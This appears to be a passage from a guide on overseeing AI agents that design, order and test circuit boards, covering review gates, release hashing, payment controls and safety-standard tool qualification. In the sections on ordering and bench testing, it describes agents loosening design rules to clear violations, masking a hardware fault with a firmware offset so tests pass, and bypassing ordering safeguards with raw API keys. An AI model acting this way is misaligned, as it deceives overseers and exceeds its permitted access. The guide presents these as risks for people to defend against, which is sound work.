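| Differences | Text comparison | Both drawings, netlist and parts-list comparisons | Both versions of each layer, drawn together | Exported files drawn over the approved layout |
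| Check results | Requirements without a number or a test | ERC and parts-list checks | DRC and schematic-to-layout agreement | Manufacturability analysis and file hashes |
| Exclusions | Requests that the agent left out | Flagged pins, power flags | Ignored violations, changed rules | Every exclusion still in force |
| Assumptions | Values that the agent filled in | Currents, temperatures, type of charger | Board thickness, manufacturer's process | Material, copper thickness, assembly options |
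| Datasheet pages | For any part that the request names | Limits, pin table and example circuit | Footprint drawing and placement advice | Orientation mark of each chip |

The check results come from the clean machine, not from the agent's own runs. If an AI reviewer has examined the schematic, its unresolved findings belong in the packet too. An engineer has to separate real faults from false alarms in these findings, since *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of chip code rarely miss bugs but often reject correct designs.

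Each critical choice needs its own short entry. Dumont and colleagues' review tool offers a good model, because every comment includes a verdict for each pin, a link to the datasheet and a highlighted piece of the schematic. For the thermometer's regulator, the entry could be:

```text
Choice        U2, 3.3-volt regulator in an SOT-223 package
Requirement   400 mA, in a closed case at up to 40 °C
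Evidence      Datasheet page 5: 60 °C per watt, limit 125 °C
Calculation   (5 − 3.3) × 0.4 × 60 = 41 °C rise, so about 81 °C
Assumption    The board sheds heat as well as the datasheet's test board
Not checked   How much the regulator warms the sensor
```

The last two lines are the most useful to a reviewer because they show where the calculation could be wrong. The agent should have to fill them in for every entry, and the reviewer should be suspicious if the answer is "none".

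Rejecting a design should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form with ten fields, reviewers will approve some boards they have doubts about. One sentence about what is wrong is enough for the agent to start correcting the design.

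### What the reviewer does without the agent

The reviewer should look at the drawing and note any concerns before reading the agent's summary, then compare the two. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, but inspectors in teams showed no such drop in effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs still found more than people working alone in both arrangements, so a review is still useful even if the reviewer reads the summary first.

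The reviewer also needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For each critical part, the reviewer downloads the datasheet from the manufacturer's website and finds the pin table and the limits without using the agent's page references. This takes a few minutes per part and catches cases where the agent has used the datasheet for a different version of the part, which would make every quotation in the packet accurate but irrelevant.

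The reviewer also repeats at least one important calculation by hand and traces the power from the connector to every chip. At the layout gate, the reviewer can test the footprints with a full-size paper print, without relying on the library. At the requirements gate, the reviewer should talk to whoever will use the device, because an agent that has only the written request cannot tell what is missing from it.

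A reviewer may ask the agent questions, such as why a net takes a long detour. The reviewer should check the agent's answer, and the packet should record it along with the decision.

### A checklist for the thermometer board

A checklist should be short enough that people actually use it, and it should concentrate on faults that the automatic checks can miss. For this board, 11 items are enough:

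**Requirements**

1. The accuracy, highest air temperature, largest current and type of case are all written down, with numbers where possible.
2. The person who asked for the thermometer has confirmed where it will be used.

**Schematic**

3. CC1 and CC2 each have their own 5.1-kilohm resistor to ground.
4. The sensor's and microcontroller's datasheets allow a 3.3-volt supply.
5. The regulator stays below its temperature limit at the largest current, by the reviewer's own calculation.
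6. The reviewer can explain every pin flagged as unconnected.

**Layout**

7. The regulator's pads are in the order shown in the manufacturer's drawing.
8. The sensor is far from the regulator, and no ground copper carries heat between them.
9. The 5-volt trace is wide enough at its narrowest point, and the USB-C socket is at the board's edge.

**Release**

10. The files come from the approved commit and, in a separate viewer, show both copper layers, the outline and the holes.
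11. The parts list has the approved part numbers and resistor values.

The reviewer should write down what they observed for each checklist item, such as "81 °C, limit 125 °C", instead of ticking a box. This takes a few seconds longer, but it lets someone else check the entry later. When a fault gets past review, the team adds an item that would have caught it and considers removing one that an automatic check now covers.

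### How many faults get through every layer

The earlier calculation for two AI reviewers also works for the whole series of checks. Suppose the automatic checks find 60% of the faults in a design, an AI reviewer finds 50% and an engineer finds 70%. These rates are illustrative, not measured. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

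Now suppose that a fifth of all faults are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because they all rely on the same incomplete requirements. If the original rates apply to the remaining four-fifths, the share that escapes is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.06 = 0.248, or about 25%

This raises the chance that at least one fault reaches the factory from 27% to 76% for a design that starts with five faults, assuming each escapes detection independently of the others.

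A fourth check that found 60% of the visible faults would only reduce the share of faults that escape from 25% to 22%. A check that found half of the hidden faults and no visible ones would reduce it to 15%. Asking the user where the thermometer will hang could be such a check, and it costs far less than another reviewer.

### How much approval is enough

In Siemens' podcast *Trust is good, control is better*, Antonio Becerra Esteban of the design-software company CELUS argues that engineers have to be "the owners of every step, of every decision" and would not want to rely on an AI autorouter without checking its work. In Electronic Design's *AI as a Copilot Keeps Engineers in Control of Electronics Design* (2026), Tobias Pohl, also of CELUS, similarly calls for automation that keeps the engineer as the principal decision-maker. CELUS sells software designed to be used this way.

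Independent evidence supports part of this view. In *pcbGPT*, King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026) tested a system that draws schematics from written requirements. Its best model succeeded on the first attempt in 90% of cases overall but only 72% on hard tasks, and they conclude that the system cannot yet replace expert review. Someone also needs the authority to stop an order when there is a fault, and a decision that nobody on the team is responsible for may go unchecked.

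The opposing argument is that routine approval adds delay without adding safety, so it should shrink as agents improve. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who no longer approves individual actions in any of his coding work but still reviews by hand whatever affects other teams. The hardware team in AllSpice's trial projected that AI review would let it use 9 engineers per review cycle instead of 12.

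Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish approving individual actions from approving design decisions. An engineer can be responsible for the choice of regulator without approving each of the 20 tool calls that put it on the board, and the evidence on fatigue is a good reason not to require those approvals. It is harder to decide whether to remove the design gates too once agents are good enough.

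Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to calculate this. Checking stops being worthwhile when the share of faulty designs falls below:

q = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is present, c is the cost of an escape, and R is the cost of correcting the fault before release, all in minutes of work. To be 95% confident that the true share is below q, a team needs about 3 ÷ q designs in a row without a fault, each one thoroughly checked. The table assumes that finding a fault and correcting it take 30 minutes each, and that an engineer costs $100 an hour:

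| Cost of a respin | Checking is worthwhile above | Clean designs needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 33% faulty | 8 |
| $3,000 | 1.7% faulty | 176 |
| $44,000 | 0.11% faulty | About 2,600 |

So both sides can be right about different boards. A hobbyist could reasonably stop reviewing cheap prototypes after a few successes in a row, while a company whose respins are expensive will probably never collect enough evidence to stop. The calculation leaves out delays and injuries, and the law requires a review for some products regardless of the result.

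As agents improve, reviewers can spend less time on each design long before they can stop checking. In Lijo's model, as long as checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold fall in the share of faulty designs saves about 2.3κ of checking time, or 69 minutes with the figures above. The risk is in cutting the time too early. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts it was checking had a tenth of their real error rate. Compared with when it knew the real rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and the share of drafts in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment did not involve people, but human reviewers could also check too little if a manager tells them that a new agent hardly ever makes mistakes.

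A clean record is not enough to remove a gate, because a careless reviewer also produces one. The team needs three kinds of evidence, all from the current agent and the same type of board:

- The number of clean designs is high enough for the cost of a respin, and somebody checked each one thoroughly.
- Reviewers at this gate found most of the planted faults, so they would probably have noticed real ones.
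- The few real faults that the gate did catch would also have been caught at a later gate, at little extra cost.

The team can then skip the gate on half of its designs, chosen at random, and compare how many faults turn up later in each half. A team that makes few boards a year will detect only a large difference this way, so somebody should keep auditing a sample of the skipped designs. The team restores the gate if a fault that the gate should have caught gets through, or if the model, the harness or the type of board changes.

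The schematic gate is probably the easiest to shorten, because automatic checks already cover much of it. The requirements gate should be among the last to be removed, because later checks rarely catch a forgotten requirement.

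## Ordering, and testing the first boards

Until the order is placed, a team can repair almost any mistake by restoring a file. After that, whether a mistake can still be fixed depends on how quickly the factory starts work. JLCPCB will not cancel an assembled order once it has begun making the bare boards. Seeed's *How can I cancel my Fusion order?* gives customers one hour to cancel. If an agent placed an order at two in the morning, that hour would pass before anybody woke up. The team should therefore treat every order as final and finish its checks before ordering.

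### Releasing the files

The release gate should end with one person approving one exact set of files. For the thermometer board, the procedure has seven steps:

1. An engineer freezes the design by tagging the commit that passed the layout gate. Nobody changes it during the release.
2. The clean machine that ran the final checks generates the files in an empty folder, so no older export can end up in the package.
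3. The same machine calculates one hash for the whole package.
4. The engineer opens the files in a viewer that is not part of KiCad.
5. A program works out the netlist from the exported files and compares it with the schematic.
6. The engineer checks the part numbers, stock, quantity, board thickness and surface finish.
7. A named person approves the hash, and the audit log records the approval.

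A short script can do steps 2 and 3:

```bash
set -e
mkdir release
kicad-cli pcb export gerbers --output release/ \
  --layers F.Cu,B.Cu,F.Mask,B.Mask,F.Paste,F.SilkS,B.SilkS,Edge.Cuts \
  thermometer.kicad_pcb
kicad-cli pcb export drill --output release/ thermometer.kicad_pcb
kicad-cli pcb export pos --format csv --units mm \
  --output release/placement.csv thermometer.kicad_pcb
kicad-cli sch export bom --output release/parts.csv thermometer.kicad_sch
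cp order.txt release/

cd release
sha256sum * > ../manifest.txt
sha256sum ../manifest.txt
```

The script stops if a `release` folder already exists. Its last line prints the hash for approval, which covers every file in the package.

One of those files, `order.txt`, contains the choices that somebody will enter in the manufacturer's order form:

```text
Design     thermometer, revision B, commit 4c1e9a7
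Boards     5, all assembled, parts on the front
Material   FR-4, 2 layers, 1.6 mm thick, 35 µm copper
Finish     lead-free HASL (a thin coat of solder)
Price      at most $200, with shipping and tax
```

These choices need approval because the Gerber files do not settle them. JLCPCB works only from the Gerber files and the order form, and ignores PDFs, spreadsheets and other notes in the uploaded archive. PCBWay, another manufacturer, gives the example of a customer who selects a thickness of 1.0 mm on the form when text in the files specifies 1.6 mm. PCBWay emails the customer to ask which is right, but a factory that ignores such text would make the 1.0 mm board.

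Drimer notes in *Submitting a PCB* that a separate viewer shows the board in different colours, which can make a mistake stand out. The manufacturer's own preview is no substitute, since JLCPCB warns that its preview may not show the board exactly as intended.

The netlist comparison finds export faults that are hard to see. Suppose the engineer moved a via on the 3.3-volt net by 2 mm, but the package contains the old drill file. The copper layers look perfect, but the hole is in the wrong place, so the front and back halves of the net no longer meet. Software for preparing manufacturing data can follow the copper through the holes and list the pads that are joined:

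```text
Schematic   +3V3:  U2.2, C3.1, U1.1, U3.5
Files       +3V3:  U2.2, C3.1, U1.1   |   U3.5
```

The sensor, U3, would have no power. The program should take its reference netlist from the schematic, because a netlist exported from the layout would repeat any mistake in the layout.

Part numbers need a last check on the manufacturer's website. JLCPCB's order page selects matching parts automatically, but the company warns that they may be wrong and accepts no responsibility for parts the customer has confirmed. It also leaves a part off the board if the part does not match its footprint.

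Stock figures can mislead an agent. Eyalm321's *jlcpcb-mcp* describes an automation server for JLCPCB's catalogue and ordering. It reports two separate stocks, one for retail sale by the distributor LCSC and one for JLCPCB's assembly lines. A part can show zero retail stock while millions are available for assembly. An agent that read the retail figure by mistake might replace a sensor unnecessarily.

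Any change after approval, however small, voids the approval. If the regulator sells out and the agent substitutes another, the parts list changes, and so does the hash. The second approval can be quick because the manifest shows which files changed, but somebody still has to compare the new regulator's pin order and heat limits with the design. Whoever uploads the package should recalculate the hash just before uploading and stop if it differs from the one in the log.

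### What the manufacturer checks

Manufacturers mostly check whether they can make the board. Makerfabs' *Q&A FOR PCB AND PCBA* states that the company does not look for functional or design problems. Bay Area Circuits' *What value does the Engineering Review option provide* describes a paid review of manufacturing, reliability and assembly, and warns customers that it is not a complete design review. Engineers at PCBWay also look for short circuits and broken connections, but they see only the manufacturing files, so they cannot know that a USB-C pin is missing a resistor.

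An agent that sends an incomplete set of files cannot count on an error message. JLCPCB cancels an order that has no board outline or drill file, but if the solder mask layer is missing, it covers the entire board with mask, including the pads. It also misses slots that are not on the outline layer.

JLCPCB's assembly terms require at least 2.5 mm between components and the edge of the board, but the thermometer board's USB-C socket has to sit at the edge. The board also measures only 40 by 25 mm, and JLCPCB finds boards of 50 by 50 mm or less hard to cut accurately and often recommends joining several into a panel. An engineer should settle both points with the manufacturer before the release, because adding a panel or a removable edge strip changes the files.

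Drimer, writing for the manufacturer Eurocircuits, explains that all manufacturers edit their customers' files, for example to fill tiny gaps in the copper. Some let the customer inspect the edited files. According to JLCPCB's *How to confirm the production file?*, a customer who selects this option when ordering can download both the original upload and the engineer's version, then approve the new version or ask for changes. The pictures on the confirmation page are only for reference, so the customer should open the downloaded files.

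The edited files cannot match the approved hash, but the team can still hash the copy of the original upload to confirm that the factory received the right package. It can then repeat the netlist comparison on the edited version, overlay the two versions to compare them, and record the new hash. The option also creates a pause, which Drimer values as a cooling-off period. If an agent designed the board in half an hour, this may be anyone's first chance to reconsider the design overnight.

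PCBWay offers a similar pause during assembly. Its *What should I do to change gerber file, parts and BOM* describes sample pictures in which the surface-mounted parts are soldered but parts with leads through the board are only resting in their holes, so the customer can correct a backwards connector before anyone solders it.

The best time to catch a mistake depends on when the review happens. The dates below come from JLCPCB's terms, Drimer, PCBWay's *How to Place Orders for PCB and PCB Assembly?*, Eurocircuits' *Pre-production approval*, Seeed's *Will Fusion check the Gerber files after I place an order?*, NextPCB's *When will the engineers check the Gerber files?* and HQ Online's *Refund Policy*, which covers NextPCB orders.

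| Manufacturer | When engineers review the files | Last chance to stop or change the order |
|---|---|---|
| PCBWay | Before payment, within 5 to 10 minutes for simple bare boards | Safest before payment, since a wrong board later needs a new order |
| JLCPCB | After the customer submits the order | Start of board production, for assembled orders |
| Eurocircuits | After the customer submits the order | The customer's approval of the production files, if requested in time |
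| Seeed | After payment | One hour after the order |
| NextPCB | After payment | Start of production |

Correcting an order in time can also require a second payment. When a customer replaces the files for an order of assembled boards, JLCPCB cancels and refunds the old order, reserves its parts for 48 hours and calculates a new price. The original approval does not cover the new files or price.

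### Ordering through software

Manufacturers offer APIs for ordering, but mainly to business partners. JLCPCB reviews each application for access. It has one level of access for prices and a higher one for uploading files and placing orders, which is for companies that order a certain amount every month. JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* lists interfaces for bare boards, stencils, 3D printing and components, but none for assembly. PCBWay also approves each partner individually. A small team's agent would therefore probably have to order through the website, where it is harder to let the agent click one button but not another.

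An official interface lets the team separate the steps of placing an order. tscircuit's *Ordering API*, part of a tool for designing circuits in code, has one call for a quote and another for an order. MacroFab, a manufacturer, has separate calls for approving the placement of parts, creating the order and paying. The team could give an agent access to every call except the last.

The names of these calls can be misleading. PCBWay's *POST api/Pcb/PlaceOrder* describes the "PlaceOrder" call as "Add to Cart". The team should find out what each call does to its account before giving it to an agent. PlaceOrder accepts quantities from 5 to 10,000, so a valid request could order 10,000 boards when the team wanted 5.

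Eyalm321's server includes two tools that place "real, paid" orders, one for boards and one for 3D printing. Both are off by default, whereas uploads and quotes need only the account's access keys. The default is sensible, but an agent with a shell could bypass it by using the same keys to send its own request to JLCPCB, just as it could bypass the limits in a KiCad server. Keys that permit ordering should therefore be kept on a computer the agent cannot reach. If the design is confidential, the upload tool needs the same protection.

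### Who can spend the money

In September 2026, a user reported that GPT-6 Astra had ordered the parts for a music controller after being given a credit card. This one report is enough to show that an agent can complete a checkout. However, a mistaken parts order is easier to recover from than an order for faulty circuit boards, which nobody else can use. Unopened components are useful in other projects, and the seller may take them back. LCSC's *Cancel order* sets a fee of $0.50 per item for cancelling in-stock parts once the warehouse has started on the order. LCSC does not accept cancellations after shipping, and customers cannot cancel a paid order for out-of-stock parts.

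In November 2026, Svensson was more cautious with the $200 synthesizer module that Claude Fable 5.2 designed. Claude found the parts, which had to come from four vendors. But Svensson measured them and had the board revised, then uploaded the files personally.

The sequence of these purchases is worth copying. Svensson had the parts in hand before ordering the boards, so a mismatch meant revising a file instead of throwing away five boards. Submitting an order takes only a few minutes, so an agent that could pay for the boards itself would hardly have finished the project any sooner.

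For most teams, the agent should prepare the order and a person should submit it. The agent gets the quote, compares it with `order.txt` and reports any difference. The person opens the manufacturer's site, confirms the hash, quantity and price, and pays from an account that the agent cannot use. PCBWay's *How to Use Payoneer to Pay for Orders* (2026) describes a payment method that suits this arrangement. The customer creates an unpaid order, and a sales representative emails a payment link. The agent must not have access to that mailbox.

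Removing the card from an account may not prevent an agent from spending money. JLCPCB's *How to Set Up Refunds to JLC Balance?* describes an option to keep refunds as credit for later purchases. An agent logged in to an account with this credit could spend it without a card.

If a team lets an agent buy things, a prepaid card with its own spending limits is safer than the company's card. The limits should cover each order and each month, since a $250 limit per order would still allow ten wrong orders of $200. The card should work only with approved sellers, and the delivery address should be fixed. Spending limits reduce the loss from a bad purchase but don't make the purchase correct, so the files still need approval.

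The agent may also place the same order twice. If the connection fails just after it sends an order, it may see an error and send the order again. PCBWay's interface has an optional purchase order number field, where the team can put the first characters of the approved hash. Before trying again, the agent searches the existing orders for that number.

### Paying for a small first run

Even a careful release leaves some faults undiscovered. Suppose a team wants $10,000 worth of a new board, and there is a 30% chance that the design has a fault that ruins all of them. A team whose agent passed nine of ten trial boards cannot rule out a rate that high. Ordering everything at once has an expected loss of:

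0.30 × $10,000 = $3,000

The alternative is a pilot run of a few boards for $200. Assume that testing them reveals nine faults in ten. There is then a 27% chance that the team finds a fault, corrects it and pays for a second pilot, and a 3% chance that the fault gets through to the large order:

$200 + 0.27 × $200 + 0.03 × $10,000 = $554

The pilot cuts the expected cost from $3,000 to roughly $550, assuming that the correction works and leaving out the engineers' time. With the same prices and detection rate, a pilot lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2.3%.

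A faulty board requires an extra round of manufacturing with or without a pilot, but the pilot adds one more round even if the design is sound. The pilot is therefore not worthwhile if one round of delay costs more than about $2,450, the difference between the two totals.

The result depends heavily on how many faults the tests reveal. If they reveal only half, the expected cost rises to $1,730. A team that places the large order after powering up one board and seeing a light has paid for a pilot without getting most of its value. The pilot should also use the same manufacturer, parts and assembly method as the large order, since hand-soldered boards, for example, would not test the placement file.

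Testing a few boards can reveal a fault that affects every copy, such as a missing resistor, but often misses one that affects only some. If a marginal part fails on one board in twenty, a pilot of five boards has only a 23% chance of including a failure.

JLCPCB normally makes a repeat order from the previous order's production file, without another manual check. This is ideal if the pilot was faultless, because the large run will use files the team has already tested. If the pilot led to a correction, the team has to submit a new order, because JLCPCB will not change the old file and tells customers not to leave notes requesting changes. The team should also report any manufacturing fault before ordering again, or JLCPCB will cover only the first order.

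### The first power-up

JLCPCB does not power up every board it assembles or test whether components work. It promises that more than 95% of solder joints will be good if the design follows industry standards. A thermometer board with 80 joints could have three bad ones and still meet that promise. Actual quality is presumably much better, but every board in the pilot needs its own test.

The most useful tool is a bench power supply with an adjustable current limit. A USB-C charger can deliver 3 amps at 5 volts, or 15 watts, which is enough to burn a component if there is a short circuit. With the supply limited to 50 milliamps, the same fault receives at most a quarter of a watt. The engineer tests one board first and raises the limit only after each stage succeeds:

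| Stage | Limit at 5 volts | What the engineer does | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | 0 | Checks the orientation of each chip and measures the resistance from both supply nets to ground | A supply net measures close to 0 ohms |
| First power | 50 mA | Measures the 3.3-volt net | The supply stays at its limit, or the net is outside 3.2 to 3.4 volts |
| First firmware | 150 mA | Loads a small test program and reads the sensor | The microcontroller or sensor does not respond |
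| Full load | 450 mA | Connects an 8.2-ohm power resistor from 3.3 volts to ground for an hour | The regulator is much hotter than calculated |
| Real use | USB-C charger | Runs the board in its case beside an ordinary thermometer | The readings differ by more than the requirements allow |

The resistor draws 3.3 V ÷ 8.2 Ω, or about 0.4 amps. By the earlier calculation, this should warm the regulator by about 41 °C, to 63 °C on a 22 °C bench. If the regulator reaches 90 °C instead, the board sheds heat less well than the datasheet's test board, and the regulator could overheat in a hot case.

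The last stage needs a charger and a cable with USB-C at both ends to reveal missing resistors on the USB-C pins. A bench supply connected directly to the 5-volt net cannot reveal them. An older cable with a rectangular USB-A plug cannot either, because a USB-A port supplies 5 volts whether or not the resistors are present.

The limit also protects the board from testing mistakes like the one that burned out Svensson's resistor. A multimeter set to measure current acts almost like a wire between its probes, so touching them to a supply net and ground causes a short circuit.

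The engineer should keep one board from the pilot untouched. If the others develop a fault, comparing them with the spare can show whether the fault came from the factory or from the tests.

### When the agent controls the bench

An agent connected to the instruments can measure what the board does instead of relying on a person's description. It can load firmware, read the voltage, change the program and try again within minutes. Overnight, it could raise the load from 0 to 400 milliamps in steps of 10 and record the sensor's error at each step, which few engineers would have the patience to do by hand.

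The agent can also destroy the board with a single call. Many bench supplies accept short text commands, and the one that sets 5 volts differs by only a digit or two from the one that sets 15. The agent should therefore not send these commands itself. A small program between the agent and the supply can offer one function with fixed limits:

```python
def power_on(amps):
    if not 0 < amps <= 0.15:
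        raise ValueError("A person must approve a higher limit")
    supply.write("OUTP OFF")
    supply.write("VOLT 5.0")
    supply.write(f"CURR {amps}")
    supply.write("OUTP ON")
```

The engineer also sets the supply's overvoltage protection by hand, in case this program has a bug. The agent must not be responsible for detecting emergencies, because a model can take many seconds to read a measurement and respond, while a power supply limits its current in a fraction of a second. A separate timer should switch the output off if the agent stops responding, and nobody should leave a board running unattended if it has a battery or a heater.

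Loading firmware is usually reversible, but some microcontrollers have settings that can't be undone, including ones that disable the programming connection. The tool for loading firmware should block writes to those settings. Faulty firmware can also damage hardware by driving a pin high while another chip holds the same net low. The first program on a new board should therefore leave unused pins as inputs and activate the others one at a time.

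An agent can also hide a hardware fault in software. Suppose the thermometer reads 4 °C too high because the regulator warms the sensor. An agent told to make the reading match the reference could subtract 4 °C in the firmware, and the test would pass. But the correction would be wrong as soon as the board drew more or less current. Changes to the firmware need the same kind of review as changes to the design rules, with every new correction factor listed for an engineer to explain.

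The agent should not control both the firmware and the test used to check it. The acceptance limits should be in a folder the agent cannot change, and the reference thermometer should send its readings straight to the test program. The audit log should record each board's serial number, the hash of its firmware, the instrument settings and the raw measurements. If the results show that the board needs revising, the agent can prepare the revision, but the revised board must go through the whole release procedure again.

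## Boards whose failure can injure someone

If the thermometer board fails, its owner usually loses only the thermometer, but a faulty motor-control board in a car can start a fire or give a mechanic an electric shock. Engineers have long used imperfect software to design such products, so safety standards already include methods for deciding how far to trust a design tool. These methods depend more on whether someone would notice the tool's mistakes than on how good the tool is.

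### How ISO 26262 rates a design tool

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and part 8 covers software tools. A team rates each use of a tool separately, because a program can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation from a German testing company, describes a procedure that also works for an agent:

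1. List the uses of the tool, with the inputs and outputs of each.
2. List the errors the tool could make in each use.
3. Rate the tool impact (TI). As Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, explains, TI1 applies only if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to reveal one. Every other use is TI2.
4. Rate the tool error detection (TD). TD1 means high confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or detect the error, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.
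5. Read the tool confidence level (TCL) from this table:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1, the team has nothing more to do. At TCL2 or TCL3, it has to qualify the tool, which means documenting evidence that the tool is reliable enough for this use. The evidence can be experience from earlier use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation by testing, or proof that the vendor developed the tool under a safety standard. Which evidence is suitable depends on both the TCL and the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. In TÜV SÜD's tables, the most strongly recommended methods for a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D are validation and development under a safety standard.

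Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* argues that a tool confidence level (TCL) describes how a team uses a tool, so a tool can't "achieve" one, although a vendor may advertise that it has. A vendor's TCL1 rating therefore applies only to a buyer whose checks are equivalent to those the vendor assumed.

### The same agent with and without independent checks

Suppose an agent routes the board that drives a 400-volt cooling compressor in an electric car, after engineers have drawn the schematic and placed the components. The copper traces the agent lays out go into the product, so the agent's impact is TI2 however capable the model is.

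One team has strong checks that the agent cannot influence. The other team lets the agent run the design rule check in the agent's own copy, and the team then runs the motor for ten minutes.

| Possible error | Strong checks | Rating | Weak checks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage copper is too close to the 12-volt side | An engineer's spacing rules, a second engineer's measurements and an insulation test | TD1 | The motor runs normally | TD3 |
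| A motor trace is too narrow | A width rule and temperature measurements at full load | TD1 | Somebody might smell it | TD3 |
| Interference distorts the current measurement | Inspection of that net and comparison with a reference meter | TD1 | The motor runs normally | TD3 |
| The agent loosens a rule to remove a violation | A clean machine restores the approved rules | TD1 | The report shows zero errors | TD3 |

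The two teams use the same agent on the same board, but the first reaches TCL1 and the second TCL3. TÜV SÜD describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence", which fits the second team because it relies on somebody happening to smell an overheated trace. TÜV SÜD's presentation also shows that a tool can move from TCL3 to TCL1 when its detection rating improves from TD3 to TD1. The second team could do this by adding the missing checks.

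A cautious team rates the whole use by the error that is hardest to detect. If the first team stopped comparing the current readings with a reference meter, it might have only medium confidence of finding the third error. The agent's routing would then be rated TCL2, even though the other three errors would still be easy to detect.

The ratings also don't reflect how often a tool makes errors, which matters more for agents than for ordinary tools. TD1 requires "high" confidence but sets no number, and Siemens calls the rating subjective. Suppose the checks catch 95% of dangerous errors. If a tool makes such an error on one board in 100, one board in 2,000 gets through with a fault, but if an agent makes one on every second board, one in 40 does. The tool and the agent could both be rated TCL1, so the team still needs to measure how often its agent fails.

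Tools that check the design also need a rating, because they can miss errors. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) rate a language-model tool at NVIDIA that reviews software requirements. They give it TI2 because it can influence safety requirements, even though it cannot edit them, and TD1 because other safeguards and later activities should catch its errors. They therefore expect TCL1, but they do not allow its findings to be the only evidence that requirements are adequate.

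Di Miscio and Saracino recommend introducing AI reviewers first and letting AI generate design documents only once the reviewers are reliable. A reviewer's false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, while a generator can put a new fault into the product. A hardware team could follow the same order by having an agent review its motor boards for a year before letting an agent route them.

### Industrial equipment and aircraft

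IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, from which many industries derive their own. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, describes its three classes of support tools. The definitions refer to executable code, so the circuit-board examples below are analogies:

| Class | What the tool can do | Circuit-board equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that ends up in the executable code | A text editor for the requirements |
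| T2 | Tests or verifies, so it can miss a fault but not create one | A design rule check or an AI reviewer |
| T3 | Produces output that can end up in the executable code | An agent that routes the board |

Unlike TCL, these classes do not depend on how likely anyone is to catch an error. The compressor board's agent would be T3 for both teams, so both would need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. This requirement fits a language model poorly, because the model has no specification of what it will do with a given board.

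The draft third edition is closer to the ISO 26262 approach. According to EL-Sayed's November 2024 account, it sets a required confidence level from 1 to 4 based on the tool's impact, the importance of the safety function and how the user can detect errors. A tool that generates design output for the most critical functions needs level 1 if the user can detect errors in the output itself, level 3 if the user can detect them only in data derived from that output, and level 4 if the user can do neither. A check on the routed layout therefore lowers the required level more than a check on the exported Gerber files.

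The new edition may also settle whether the tool rules apply to circuit boards. According to IEC, the revised hardware part refers to software support tools, and voting on it closed on November 13, 2026. The consultancy Gofore (2025) expected the main parts to become official in 2027.

For aircraft electronics, the corresponding guidance is DO-254. The US aviation regulator explains how to apply it in the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). The clarifications on tools are in its section on custom chips, so a team designing a circuit board should agree with the regulator on how they apply. The assessment starts with these questions:

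- **Which tool is it?** The record includes the tool's revision and the environment it needs. For an agent, this means at least the model, the harness and the automation server.
- **What is it for?** The team identifies the design or verification activity that the tool supports, along with its limitations.
- **Does anyone independently assess its output?** The assessment has to cover the errors the tool could introduce or miss. If it covers all of them, the team does not need to qualify the tool.
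- **Does the tool have a relevant history?** The team needs data showing that earlier use resembles the proposed use. For a design tool, history alone is not enough.

The team also has to review the layout tools' reports, rather than rely on an agent's summary, to confirm that each tool ran properly.

### Why agents are hard to qualify

In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) argues that AI output is probabilistic, while qualification relies on predictable behaviour. A conventional autorouter that routes a test board correctly will normally do so again if the version, input and settings stay the same, but an agent may choose a different path each time. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, concludes that a person has to stay involved until the standards change.

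A provider may also update the hosted model behind an agent under the same product name, or withdraw the version a team has tested. A team can ask for a fixed version but usually cannot inspect the provider's servers to confirm that nothing else has changed. Running an open-weight model on the team's own computers avoids this problem, because the team can store the model file and its hash for as long as it needs them. However, the best open-weight model may be worse at routing than a hosted one.

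Evidence about one version of a tool may not apply to the next. TÜV SÜD limits a tool certificate to the certified versions, and EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires each new version to be qualified. Siemens rejects claims that a certificate covers all future versions. An upgrade can introduce new kinds of error even if it makes an agent better on average.

Testing alone would take far too long. Under the rule used earlier to decide when reviews can stop, a team would need about 3,000 boards in a row without a dangerous error to show that an agent makes such errors on fewer than one board in 1,000. EL-Sayed similarly calculates that, for software already in service, it takes three million hours without a failure to show a rate below one failure per million hours. The provider would probably replace the model long before the team finished.

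### Checking the output instead of trusting the tool

The best reply to these problems is that a team does not have to qualify the agent if it can verify the board. Although the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the finished layout is a fixed file in which engineers can measure every trace. Those measurements remain valid whichever model produced the layout.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in 2026 that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification according to the risk. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) likewise points out that safety-critical industries already use tools with uncertified internals, as long as qualified people verify the results. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) treats a language model as a generator of drafts and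 leaves the decision to verification tools, but it regards the result only as evidence towards certification.

Fully verifying such a board is difficult. A spacing check only catches violations of the limits it is given, and ABB's 400-volt motor drive passed its check despite serious spacing faults. A test of the finished board might also have missed them, because insulation that holds in a dry laboratory can fail after years of dust and moisture.

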